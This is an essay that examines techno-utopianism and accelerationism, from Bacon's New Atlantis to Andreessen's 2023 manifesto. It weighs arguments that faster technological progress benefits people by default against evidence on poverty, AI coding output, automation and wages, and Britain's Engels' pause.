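# Techno-utopianism and the case against assuming that technological progress reliably benefits humanity

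## What techno-utopianism is and where it came from

Techno-utopianism is the belief that technological progress, left to run or pushed faster, will bring about a radically better society. People who hold it usually concede that technology does harm, but they expect later inventions to repair the harm and progress to lead eventually to a world without scarcity, with little disease and perhaps without death. Socialists, liberals and libertarians have all held some version of this belief. It matters to anyone deciding about a new technology because, if progress reliably makes people better off, whoever wants to slow, steer or forbid the technology has to justify doing so.

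In the 1970s, the philosopher Bernard Gendron broke modern techno-utopianism into four steps: a technological revolution is under way, technological growth will continue at least at its present rate, that growth will end economic scarcity, and the end of scarcity will remove every major social evil. Each step depends on the one before it, and many people accept the first two but doubt the last. The inventor Ray Kurzweil comes close to accepting all four, since he expects machine intelligence to end poverty, illness and ageing within decades.

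Techno-optimism is the milder view that technology will probably, on balance, make things better. The philosopher John Danaher has defended a modest form of it, and the statistician Nate Silver also holds it. Silver reviewed the roughly 108 statements in the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a 2023 essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and agreed with 84 percent of them. He still objected to speeding up artificial intelligence (AI) because it could lead to human extinction.

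Accelerationism is the view that people should deliberately speed up technological development. Someone can hold this view without being a utopian, or expecting the technology to turn out well. The British accelerationist philosopher Nick Land, for example, welcomed runaway capitalism and computing in the 1990s while writing that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

Technological determinism often accompanies all of these ideas. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, describes it as the belief that technology is the main driver of social change. A determinist would, for example, give the printing press most of the credit for mass literacy. Techno-utopians also believe that the changes are good, which determinism alone does not imply.

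### From Bacon's island to Bellamy's Boston

Francis Bacon's *The New Atlantis* was published in 1627, the year after he died. In it, European sailors lost in the Pacific find an island whose most honoured institution is a research college called Salomon's House. Its fellows lengthen life, cure diseases, imitate the flight of birds and build boats that travel under water. One of them says the college's purpose is "the effecting of all things possible". *Francis Bacon's New Atlantis* (Francis Bacon Research Trust, 2020) treats this phrase as part of a summary of the book.

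Bacon's *New Atlantis*, the founding text of techno-utopianism, describes the laboratory of an ideal commonwealth but not its laws. According to his executor, Bacon had meant to write those too, but never did. The laboratory's fellows, who number thirty-six according to *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon*, a commentary on the fable, decide which technologies the public gets. When they tour the cities, they announce only such inventions "as we think good". They also swear an oath to conceal discoveries they judge unfit for release, in some cases even from the state.

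The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and politician of the French Revolution, forecast continued human progress in his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*. He wrote it while hiding from the Jacobin government, and it was published in 1795, after his death. Condorcet held that human perfectibility is "truly indefinite", and that progress might vary in speed but would never reverse unless there was a natural cataclysm. He extrapolated from the past, reasoning that people forecast natural events from experience even when they don't know the underlying laws, and that it was reasonable to forecast humanity's future the same way. He predicted more food from less land, medicine that would extend life without any fixed limit, and growing equality both between nations and within them.

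Condorcet also asked whether prosperity might swell the population until progress ended in "degeneracy and destruction". He answered that the danger was far off, and that by the time it came, people would be enlightened enough to limit births because they would understand that they owe future people happiness and not mere existence. This answer assumes that people will become wise enough before the danger arrives, and nothing in his historical method shows that they will.

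A century later, Americans were writing their own versions of the idea. The historian Howard Segal, in *Technological Utopianism in American Culture* (1985), studied twenty-five Americans who published such visions between 1883 and 1933. Most are now obscure, but Edward Bellamy is still famous. In his novel *Looking Backward* (1888), a man falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in 2000, when the state owns all industry, citizens retire at forty-five, music reaches every home by telephone wire, and poverty and most crime have disappeared. Another of the twenty-five, King Camp Gillette, proposed gathering most of the continent's population into one city powered by Niagara Falls, before he made his fortune in razors. Segal's utopians expected the better society to arrive in their own country within about a century, through the extension of machinery that already existed, which made their visions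 closer to plans than Bacon's fable had been.

Technological utopias did not require free markets. Bellamy's Boston has a command economy, and the Bolsheviks also promised a machine age. The historian Asif Siddiqi calls technological utopianism a "millenarian mantra" of the Soviet Union from its inception. Some technological utopians also promoted eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children, at a time when several American states were sterilising people by force. Present-day critics emphasise the link to eugenics.

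### Extropians, Kurzweil and e/acc

By the 1990s the politics had reversed. Around Silicon Valley, and in the pages of *Wired* magazine, writers expected networked computers to free individuals from big government and old hierarchies. The extropians went furthest, hoping for radically longer lives, settlement of space and minds that run on computers. They gathered around *Extropy*, a journal that the philosopher Max More co-founded in 1988. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once worked within this intellectual world and now attacks it, lists "perpetual progress" and "self-transformation" among their values in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Torres describes them as the first organised transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing. The extropians looked to technology for the perfectibility that Condorcet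 had expected mostly from education and good laws.

Techno-utopians expected AI to do much of the engineering. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) names Hans Moravec, Marvin Minsky, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Kurzweil as writers who argued between 1988 and 1999 that machines would overtake human intelligence early in the twenty-first century. Yudkowsky and Bostrom later became two of the best-known people warning that such machines could kill everyone.

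Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that each technical advance supplies tools for the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. In a 2001 essay, he estimated that the coming century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The figure follows if the rate doubles every decade and each decade is credited with the rate it reaches by its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. But the doubling is an assumption, and *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces the "singularitarian" movement around such forecasts partly to the exponential improvement of computer hardware, which is one technology among many. (The singularity is the moment when change outruns human understanding.) A rate of progress in this sense also measures only how much people can do, not whether they do anything good with it.

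Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 among pseudonymous accounts on Twitter, chiefly "Beff Jezos", whom *Forbes* later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon, and "bayeslord". The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and that has put a lot of money into AI safety. Drawing on thermodynamics, the founders argued that living things arise because matter tends towards arrangements that capture and dissipate more energy, and that markets and machine intelligence continue this tendency. They concluded that people should help it along and that regulation gets in its way. Even if the physics were right, it would not follow that people should help, because a tendency in nature is no evidence that its results are good for anyone. The founders also said openly that they had no special attachment to biological life as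 the carrier of intelligence.

### What the manifesto claims

Andreessen, who co-created the Mosaic web browser and co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the most widely read statement of accelerationism on the firm's website on 16 October 2023. It is about 5,000 words long, and the political scientist Henry Farrell counted 113 uses of "We believe" in it. The policies Andreessen attacks would restrict companies the firm invests in, which is a reason to check his claims carefully, though it doesn't make any of them false.

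Andreessen (2023) argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that everything good comes from growth, which has three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth. The rest of his argument depends most on his claim that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or technology caused it. He supports this with examples of technologies that addressed such problems, including the Green Revolution for starvation, electric light for darkness and vaccines for pandemics.

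In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Marc Andreessen argues that markets spread the benefits of technology and that prices convey information no central planner could collect. He holds that technology raises productivity and therefore wages, and that comparative advantage keeps people in work however good machines become. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture about 2 percent of the value they create, and concludes that invention in a market is "inherently philanthropic", by a ratio of 50 to 1.

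Andreessen, borrowing a term from Land, calls the combination of technology and markets the techno-capital machine and describes it as an endless upward spiral. He cites Kurzweil's law and defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" to ensure that the law holds, although a true law would hold without such effort. He also insists that the machine is not anti-human, whereas Land thought it was. He sees AI as a universal problem solver that could prevent deaths, so he counts the deaths that result from slowing it down as "a form of murder". He wants everyone to have as much energy as people in rich countries use, then a thousand times that, and he wants the population to grow to 50 billion or more.

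Andreessen writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, which he thinks has operated under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". His list of enemies also includes stagnation, central planning, bureaucracy, speech control, credentialed experts who never face the consequences of their advice, the wish for fewer people and less energy, monopolies and regulatory capture. Many critics of the technology industry would agree with him about the last two. He especially condemns the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that allows restrictions before anyone has proved harm, as "deeply immoral". Fortune (2023) read the essay as mostly a defence of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism, and the list of enemies supports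 that reading. Instead of references, the essay ends with a list of "patron saints", including Kurzweil, Land, both e/acc accounts and the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti. Andreessen paraphrases Marinetti's 1909 manifesto, replacing "poetry" with "technology".

Andreessen's manifesto forecasts a spiral that never stops and makes everyone rich, which is utopian whatever view of human nature goes with it. The essay doesn't explain how the spiral could break for good, except through people who slow it. The physicist Mark Buchanan, an optimist himself, also thought techno-utopianism was the better label. Andreessen denies being utopian, saying that he takes people as they are and borrowing the economic historian Brad DeLong's phrase "slouching toward Utopia". He is half right, because Condorcet thought human beings themselves would improve without limit and Andreessen mostly doesn't.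 The manifesto affirms the first three of Gendron's four steps but hedges the fourth, since its promise covers only "material" problems.

### Two older doubts

In his 1987 essay "Does Improved Technology Mean Progress?", Leo Marx, a historian of American culture, argued that Enlightenment figures such as Benjamin Franklin and Thomas Jefferson valued science and machinery as means to a political end, a just and self-governing society. During the nineteenth century, people began to treat railways and rising output as progress in themselves and lost sight of that end. Marx concluded that improved technology could mean progress, but only for people who could answer the question "progress toward what?" By the manifesto's reasoning, the answer would be growth, which is roughly the substitution Marx criticized.

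Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came to believe Kurzweil's forecasts after a conversation with him in 1998, and he feared that technological progress might kill us. He explained why in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy wrote that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, whereas genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might one day require only knowledge. Their products might also copy themselves, so a small group or a single accident could do damage without any natural limit. He proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous lines of work.

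### One utopian ancestry?

Joy accepted Kurzweil's predictions about machines but did not want the paradise Kurzweil described. Many of the people who now warn about extinction do want it, and Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru base a critique on this. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is nearly the same as extropianism, rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, and longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

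According to the Truthdig essay, AI's boosters and its "doomers" both look forward to abundance, immortality and a civilisation among the stars. Both see artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people across most tasks, as the quickest way there, but they differ over how likely it is to kill everyone first. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, Torres describes the futures that effective altruists and effective accelerationists want as "more or less identical".

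According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper also traces the whole family of ideologies through transhumanism back to twentieth-century eugenics, and finds the old attitudes persisting in a fixation on IQ. They add that talk of existential risk lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while escaping blame for harm they are doing now. They want developers to build narrow, well-defined systems, because nobody can design adequate tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

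The shared vision is the better supported of the two. Even Brennan, a hostile reader, grants much of it in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agreeing that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can argue with each other only because both assume that human minds are nothing unique, that the future will soon get very strange, that AI will largely decide its course and that intelligence can and should spread into space. *Making AI Inevitable* finds similar shared commitments without bringing in eugenics. Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a conversation as the beliefs of everyone who takes part. An effective altruist may worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Against TESCREALISM*, gives the example of Brian Tomasik, who belongs to the supposed bundle but opposes colonising the universe because his main aim is to prevent extreme suffering.

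The argument that these ideas descend from eugenics is weaker. Torres is right that Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society. But an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, and Bentham's Bulldog calls this inference the genetic fallacy. Having a eugenicist great-great-grandfather doesn't make someone a eugenicist. To refute an argument that AI could cause extinction, a critic has to show that a premise is false or that the conclusion doesn't follow. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs and tests three of the sceptics' own arguments in this way, including the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Judging arguments on their merits also helps Gebru and Torres, because their point about systems too general to test doesn't depend on where transhumanism came from.

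The origin of a belief still affects how much agreement about it counts as evidence. When boosters and doomers agree that AGI is close and will decide everything, their agreement is much weaker evidence if both sides learned the premise from the same few mailing lists. An outsider unaware of a shared source might take agreement between such bitter opponents as strong confirmation.

Two other disagreements don't depend on the quarrel about ancestry. The first is over who bears the burden of proof. Andreessen puts it on anyone who would slow technology down, because he thinks delay kills people. Joy put it on the builders, at least where nobody could undo a mistake. The second is over whether speed or direction matters more. Accelerationists treat technology as one quantity with one rate, and want the rate higher. Leo Marx's question doesn't fit that view, and neither does the reply to the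 manifesto by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, who would speed up some technologies and hold back others. Agreeing with Buterin that vaccines deserve more speed than engineered viruses doesn't settle who has to prove what before the work begins.

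## The argument that faster progress is good by default

Accelerationists ask anyone who would slow technology down to justify it, because they expect progress to benefit people nearly every time. They argue that inventions let people produce more with the same amount of work, and that one discovery can help billions of people because everyone can reuse the idea behind it. In their view, competition forces firms to pass most of the gain on to customers, and a richer society can pay to solve the problems that remain, including those that earlier inventions caused.

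Ideas differ from other goods because people can reuse them without using them up. A bag of seed is gone once a farmer sows it, but any number of farmers can use the same method of crop rotation. Oral rehydration solution, a mixture of sugar, salts and clean water that prevents deaths from diarrhoea, took research to develop, but its recipe costs almost nothing to copy.

Competition gradually passes the savings from new technology on to customers. A manufacturer who finds a cheaper way to make lamps earns extra profit at first, but once rivals copy the method, they undercut one another until the price falls close to the new cost. Wealth can also help societies fix the problems that remain. Victorian London built its sewers, and later cities cleaned up their air, partly because they could afford to.

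### What the long-run figures show

For most of history, about half of all children died before the age of fifteen. Max Roser's *Mortality in the past* (Our World in Data, 2019) reports nearly the same share in ancient Peru, Iron Age Mallorca, eighteenth-century Bavaria and seventeen hunter-gatherer societies. Birth rates are independent evidence of high child mortality. Couples typically had more than four children, yet populations barely grew, so a great many children must have died before having any of their own. The share who died had fallen to one in four by 1950 and is now about 4 percent. It has fallen in every country.

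Average life expectancy rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*, and more than doubled in every region. Adults live longer too, so the fall in child deaths explains only part of the rise. The number of people in extreme poverty fell from 2.3 billion in 1990 to about 808 million in 2025, an average net drop of more than 115,000 people a day, according to Roser's *The end of progress against extreme poverty?* (Our World in Data, 2025).

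These gains are enormous, but what they imply about the speed of invention is less clear. Roser attributes most of the fall in poverty to fast growth in the countries where most of the poorest people lived. In China and Indonesia, more than two-thirds of the population was extremely poor in the 1990s, and less than a tenth is now. Both countries grew largely by adopting machines and methods that richer countries already had. Their success is good evidence that people can reuse ideas, but we can't tell from it whether faster invention at the frontier would have helped them more.

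Child deaths raise the same doubt. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) reports that an estimated 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, most of them from causes that proven, cheap measures can prevent. The pace of improvement has fallen by more than 60 percent since 2015, even though invention continued. Our World in Data's *Child mortality rate* lists the conditions that together keep child deaths low: healthcare, nutrition, clean water and sanitation, maternal health and high living standards. Growth makes all of these easier to afford, so the accelerationist still has a point, but the inventions needed to save most of those 4.9 million children already existed.

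### How much innovators keep

The best-known evidence that competition passes the gains from innovation on to consumers comes from the economist William Nordhaus. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) compares profits with productivity growth in American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001 to isolate the profit that firms earn from innovating, beyond a normal return on their capital. Nordhaus estimated that innovators capture about 7 percent of an innovation's value at first, and judged that this advantage shrinks by about 20 percent a year as rivals catch up. He concluded that they keep about 2.2 percent over the innovation's whole life.

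A simplified calculation shows how an innovator's initial 7 percent share becomes 2.2 percent of the total. If an invention is worth the same amount to society every year forever, and people discount future benefits at a yearly rate *r*, the innovator's share of the total is 0.07 × *r* / (*r* + 0.20). With *r* at 9 percent, this is 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29, or about 2.2 percent. With *r* at 5 percent, it is 1.4 percent, because more weight falls on distant years, when the innovator earns almost nothing.

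Andreessen's ratio of 50 to 1 follows from this estimate, but his conclusion that invention in a market is "inherently philanthropic" does not. Nordhaus estimated how innovators and everyone else divide the gain, but he took the size of the gain from productivity statistics, which leave out most harm to bystanders. In these statistics, a machine that makes cigarettes cheaper counts as a benefit to smokers, with nothing subtracted for lung cancer. The estimate is also an average over half a century, so a few firms may have kept much more.

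Economists often use estimates like this one to argue for subsidising research, since a firm that keeps 2 percent of the value it creates will invent less than society would want. This argument is good, but the same reasoning implies that a firm that pays for only a small part of the damage it causes will take more risk than society would want.

### What compounding does

Small differences in growth rates produce large differences in income if they last. Income that grows at a rate *g* for *t* years increases by a factor of (1 + *g*)^*t*, so a century of growth at 2 percent multiplies income by about 7, and a century at 3 percent multiplies it by about 19. If two countries start with equal incomes and grow at these rates, the faster-growing one is only 10 percent richer after ten years, which voters may hardly notice, but more than two and a half times as rich after a hundred. This is why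 accelerationists regard even mild obstacles to growth as serious.

However, the comparison applies only to something that lowers the growth rate permanently. Suppose that an economy growing at 2 percent a year stops growing for one year and then resumes its earlier rate. Its income will always be about 2 percent lower than it would have been, but the percentage gap won't widen. Cutting growth from 3 percent to 2 percent for a century, by contrast, lowers final income by 62 percent. Anyone who cites a figure like that against a temporary pause on one technology needs to explain how the pause would slow growth permanently. It might do so by driving researchers out of a field, for instance, and the history of past restrictions offers some evidence on this.

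### Danaher's template

Even if the whole chain holds, it shows only that people get richer. Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism*, set out what else an optimist has to defend. He defines techno-optimism as the stance that good does or will outweigh bad, with technology as one of the main reasons, and he reconstructs the argument for it from five premises:

1. Techno-optimism is the right stance if good probably outweighs bad, now or in the future, and technology is probably one of the main reasons why.
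2. Certain facts probably hold now or will hold in the future (the facts premise).
3. Certain values are the right ones for judging whether the good prevails (the values premise).
4. Judged by those values, the facts probably mean that the good prevails (the evaluation premise).
5. Technology probably plays a key role in making this so (the technology premise).

The first premise is close to a definition, so the dispute is over the rest. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker in effect applies the template to the present, using long-run trends as his facts and values that include long life, equal rights, happiness and a clean environment. Transhumanists apply it to the future, using forecasts instead of records. Many of them think the present is rather bad, since people still age and die.

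Danaher also distinguishes strong and weak forms of this optimism. In the strong form, the good is certain to prevail by a wide margin, and technology is necessary and sufficient for this. In the weak form, the good may prevail by a small margin, and technology is important but not decisive. Accelerationists who want speed to be the default need a version close to the strong form.

### Five criticisms and the optimist's replies

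Danaher's values critique is that people disagree about what makes a life good. More income and more choice might leave someone worse off than a simple life would. The optimist can reply with what Danaher calls "pluralistic overwhelm", which means showing improvement on so many different values that the critic must explain why longer lives, less hunger and more schooling all fail to matter. This reply works well for child survival, which almost every ethical view counts as good, but less well when the list leaves out a value. For example, a list of human benefits omits the animals in factory farms, and people have bred far more of them as incomes have grown.

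The treadmill critique draws on the psychology of adaptation. People get used to improvements and then want more, so the philosopher Nicholas Agar doubts that radical new technologies would make anyone radically happier. Danaher answers that adaptation mainly affects how satisfied people feel, and that a longer life or the absence of a deadly disease stays valuable after people stop noticing it. He also mentions the philosopher David Pearce, who hopes that technology will raise people's baseline mood directly. Danaher's first answer seems right for medicine, but it gives little reason to value a slightly better phone.

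According to the sustainability critique, growth will exhaust the resources it depends on. Optimists point out that manufacturers use less material per product than they used to. An aluminium drinks can weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. Critics reply that total use is what matters, and that people use more aluminium than before once they buy more than 6.7 times as many cans. Optimists can cite the economist Julian Simon's claim that growth depends on ideas, which never run out, and that people can use ideas to switch from one resource to another. They can also give up growth and argue that a stable economy would need good technology too. Danaher considers a longer-term version of the critique, in which the universe runs out of usable energy. He admits that the optimist's best hope in that case, escape to other universes, is very speculative, but people can decide what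 to do about a technology today without settling the question.

The insufficiency critique is a stronger objection to accelerationism. People have to invent tools, and they can use them for harm, as they did with the nuclear bomb. Danaher mostly agrees, adding that a society also needs ways to generate ideas, select among them and turn them into working devices. Today markets select profitable ideas, voters select popular ones, scientists select replicable ones, and regulators select those that comply with the rules. None of these methods selects directly for what benefits people. Regulators are therefore part of the process that makes technology beneficial, at least when they do their job well. Someone who accepts this can still criticize a bad regulator, but can't treat regulation in general as an obstacle to progress.

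Danaher thinks the irrationality critique is the most serious, because nobody can reliably predict future technology. The political theorist Michael Keary makes this criticism of climate models whose designers assume steady technical improvement, when past improvement has been uneven and often due to luck. Danaher calls the critique "in a sense, unassailable", but replies that pessimists can't predict the future either, and that a cautious optimist can aim to keep what is already good without counting on unknown inventions. He adds that people who believe they can influence an outcome tend to do better, as psychologists have found in studies of couples and of patients with HIV or breast cancer.

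I find the last answer hard to extend from patients to humanity, because optimism can change behaviour for better or worse. It may lead a patient to take her medicine more regularly, but it may also lead a company to skip a safety test.

Danaher guards against this by requiring action as well as belief, and he rules out sitting back and trusting that everything will be fine.

Danaher ultimately defends the modest claim that it is at least possible that technology will play a key role in making the good prevail. Whether it does depends partly on what people do together, and they are more likely to try if they believe they can succeed. He concludes that they should hold that belief and act on it. This falls well short of a presumption in favour of speed. He thinks the good outcome depends on people choosing the right goals and building the right institutions, which may sometimes need time.

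### Better than what?

The philosopher Peter Königs thinks that Danaher defined the wrong thing. Someone who firmly believes that technology will make the world much better is surely a techno-optimist, even if she has never asked whether good outweighs bad in the world. Königs argues that people deciding about technology need to know whether it will improve the human condition. A vaccine that halves the deaths in a miserable country is worth having even if the country stays miserable.

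To account for risk, Königs would also have people consider every possible outcome of a technology and its probability, then ask whether they should prefer the technology's arrival to the status quo. In one of his examples, a technology has about an 80 percent chance of doing good and about a 20 percent chance of causing human extinction. Someone who believes this expects the technology to turn out well but is still a pessimist about it in Königs's sense. Thinking that a technology will probably be good is therefore not enough reason to go ahead with it.

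His test is better suited to policy than Danaher's, but it still compares having a technology with not having it, while the dispute over speed is usually about whether to have it now or later. Suppose that releasing a product today has a 90 percent chance of a benefit worth 100 and a 10 percent chance of a harm worth 200. The expected value is 90 − 20 = 70, so releasing it is better than not releasing it. If a year of testing loses 5 in benefits but cuts the chance of harm to 2 percent, the expected value rises to 98 − 4 − 5 = 89. With these invented numbers, an optimist about the product should want it to arrive more slowly, though she should want it at once if delay lost enough benefits or the testing found nothing.

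### From past benefits to future ones

In the 1790s, Condorcet extrapolated from past progress and correctly predicted that people would live much longer. But there had been almost no progress in child mortality to extrapolate from. About 45 percent of French children died before fifteen in the decades before he wrote, and no society had ever achieved a lasting reduction in such deaths. A careful forecaster relying on thousands of years of data would have wrongly predicted no change. The length of a trend is a poor guide to its future unless the forecaster knows what causes it and whether the cause will last.

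Extreme poverty is a current example. In the World Bank projections that Our World in Data uses, the number of extremely poor people falls to 793 million in 2030 and then rises, because most of the poorest people now live in countries whose economies have stagnated. Income per person in Madagascar is about the same as in 1950, and so low that everyone there would be extremely poor even if it were shared equally. Roser stresses that the projection assumes recent growth rates continue, and that countries have escaped stagnation before. An accelerationist can fairly say that Madagascar needs more growth, but seventy years of invention elsewhere did not produce that growth.

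World averages also hide people who became worse off. Life expectancy fell sharply during China's Great Leap Forward famine, the AIDS epidemic in sub-Saharan Africa and the Rwandan genocide, while the long-run world average kept rising. The average gain from a single technology can likewise hide who benefits. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research in which AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6 percent by the end of 2024. Experienced programmers accounted for all of the gain, although they used AI for 27 percent of their code and beginners used it for 37 percent. Wage stagnation and automation pose this problem on a much larger scale.

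Another difficulty is that only survivors can look back. Imagine 1,000 planets on which technology has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone within a century, and another 1,000 on which it is perfectly safe. A century later, about 500 of the dangerous planets still have inhabitants. Historians on these planets and on the safe ones can all truthfully write that technology has never caused extinction, so their readers can't tell from that fact alone which kind of planet they live on. Some philosophers reply that being alive is itself evidence of living on a safe planet, because twice as many safe planets have survivors, but even then the odds are only two to one. The difficulty is specific to extinction, since survivors can count smaller disasters and near misses.

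Finally, new technologies may differ in kind from the ones that produced the good record. Danaher points out that some automated systems, including AI, may replace human agency instead of serving it as tools. Reusing ideas could also become dangerous, because people can copy the recipe for a virus as easily as the recipe for a vaccine. Optimists also hope that a richer society will repair its mistakes, but it can do so only if it survives them. They answer that people have said "this time is different" about many inventions that turned out well. Their suspicion is justified, and anyone who makes this claim about a new technology should identify the mechanism that makes it different.

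### More code, but not much more software

AI coding tools show unusually clearly how an invention's effects weaken before reaching the people it should benefit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, to agents that complete whole tasks on their own. The economists matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

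Adopting all the tools raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180 percent, the number of projects by 50 percent, and the number of releases (packaged versions for people to use) by only 30 percent. Measuring progress by commits would have overstated the growth in releases sixfold.

Developers might adopt a tool just as they enter a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a popular programming tool that doesn't use AI. Its adopters' commits settled about 23 percent higher, compared with 109 percent for adopters of AI agents that work alongside the developer. Even if timing explained the whole Docker increase, most of the AI increase would remain.

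The gains probably shrink because people still have to review, test and publish what the tools write. Demirer and colleagues modelled each stage of the work as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort, and they estimated that the two are poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). If the input from the previous stage grows *x*-fold while human effort stays the same, their estimates imply that the stage's output grows by a factor of (0.75*x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3). Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. The formula gives a 54 percent increase in files changed, close to the measured increase of 51 percent. However large *x* became, the next stage's output would rise by at most 59 percent.

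The gains shrink again when software reaches the public. Developers added 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month to Apple's store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues found no rise in downloads of new apps from Google's or Chrome's stores either. The extra apps may be worse, or users may not have found them.

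Ratings and downloads are imperfect measures of benefit, since a free app with few users can matter a lot to them. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, and it covers barely a year of the newest agents. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap could narrow as AI takes over more of the later stages. If AI did all of the reviewing and publishing, releases might rise as fast as code, but users would still have limited time to try new apps.

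## Why the gains from technology can bypass most people

Even if AI tools eventually increased the output of finished software as much as they increase the output of code, programmers might not earn more. Employers could pay them more because each programmer would produce more, or hire fewer of them because the tools would do part of the job. Andreessen's manifesto allows only for the first outcome, in which technology raises productivity and productivity raises wages. Economists who study automation have a model that gives fairly precise conditions for each outcome.

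### How output can rise while wages fall

In *Automation and New Tasks*, the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a list of tasks, such as cutting cloth, checking invoices or driving a van. Employers give each task to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, so employers need people for a smaller part of production (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, so firms can sell more and need more people for the tasks that machines don't do (the productivity effect). Technology sometimes also creates new kinds of work, such as repairing aircraft or designing websites. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that this "reinstatement effect" always raises both the demand for labour and labour's share of income.

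In the simplest version of the model, workers' share of income equals the share of tasks they do, so:

wage = labour's share of tasks × output per worker

Suppose that output per worker is 100 and people do 70 percent of the tasks. The wage is 70, and the owners of the machines receive the other 30. Automation then cuts labour's share of tasks to 60 percent and raises output by 10 percent, to 110. The wage falls by about 6 percent, to 66 (0.60 × 110), while the owners' income rises from 30 to 44. Output would have to rise by about 17 percent (0.70 / 0.60 = 1.167) to keep the wage at 70. If new tasks for people brought labour's share back up to 65 percent, with output still at 110, the wage would be 71.5.

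If the stock of machines is fixed, automating a small fraction *s* of tasks raises wages only when a person costs more than four times as much as a machine for the same work. Output rises by a proportion of roughly *s* × ln(*c*), where *c* is the cost of having a person do the work divided by the cost of having a machine do it. Labour's share of income falls by *s*, which is a proportional loss of *s*/0.70 if that share starts at 0.70. The wage therefore rises only if ln(*c*) is greater than 1/0.70, or about 1.43, which means *c* must be above about 4.2.

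Most machines that replace people bring only modest savings when employers first install them. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies". If supermarket checkouts made up 1 percent of all tasks, and self-service tills did the job 20 percent more cheaply than cashiers, output would rise by about 0.2 percent, but labour's share would fall by about 1.4 percent and the average wage by about 1.2 percent. By this reasoning, a machine that saves a little is worse for wages than one that saves a lot, at least if both replace the same people.

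The calculation depends on the assumption that the number of machines is fixed. But automation raises the return on machines, so investors build more of them, which gives each remaining worker more equipment. If investors continue until the return falls back to its old level, and if markets are competitive and land is not scarce, the average wage must end up higher than it started, because production has become cheaper and only workers are left to receive the saving. The fall in wages is then temporary, but the model does not show how many years it lasts, and some workers may never recover even if the average wage does.

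Andreessen's appeal to comparative advantage doesn't show that the work left for people will pay as well as their old work. Comparative advantage implies only that people will have something to do even if machines are better at everything, because a machine busy with one task can't do another.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also used American industry data to infer how the balance between these effects has changed. They attribute the slower growth of employment over the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. On this account, American workers suffered from too much technology that displaced them and too little that created new tasks or raised productivity, which is hard to describe if technological progress can only be faster or slower overall.

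### Engels' pause

The best-known case of workers waiting a long time for their share of the gains is Britain, the first country to industrialise. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) compared output per worker with real wages, meaning what a worker's pay could buy. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent but real wages rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in 1845, about when that period was ending.

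Yearly growth rates show when wages stalled:

| Period | Output per worker, per year | Real wage, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

The worst period for wages, from 1800 to 1830, was also when the famous inventions of the industrial revolution began to affect the whole economy. Someone who started work at fifteen in 1800 would have been forty-five before the average wage rose.

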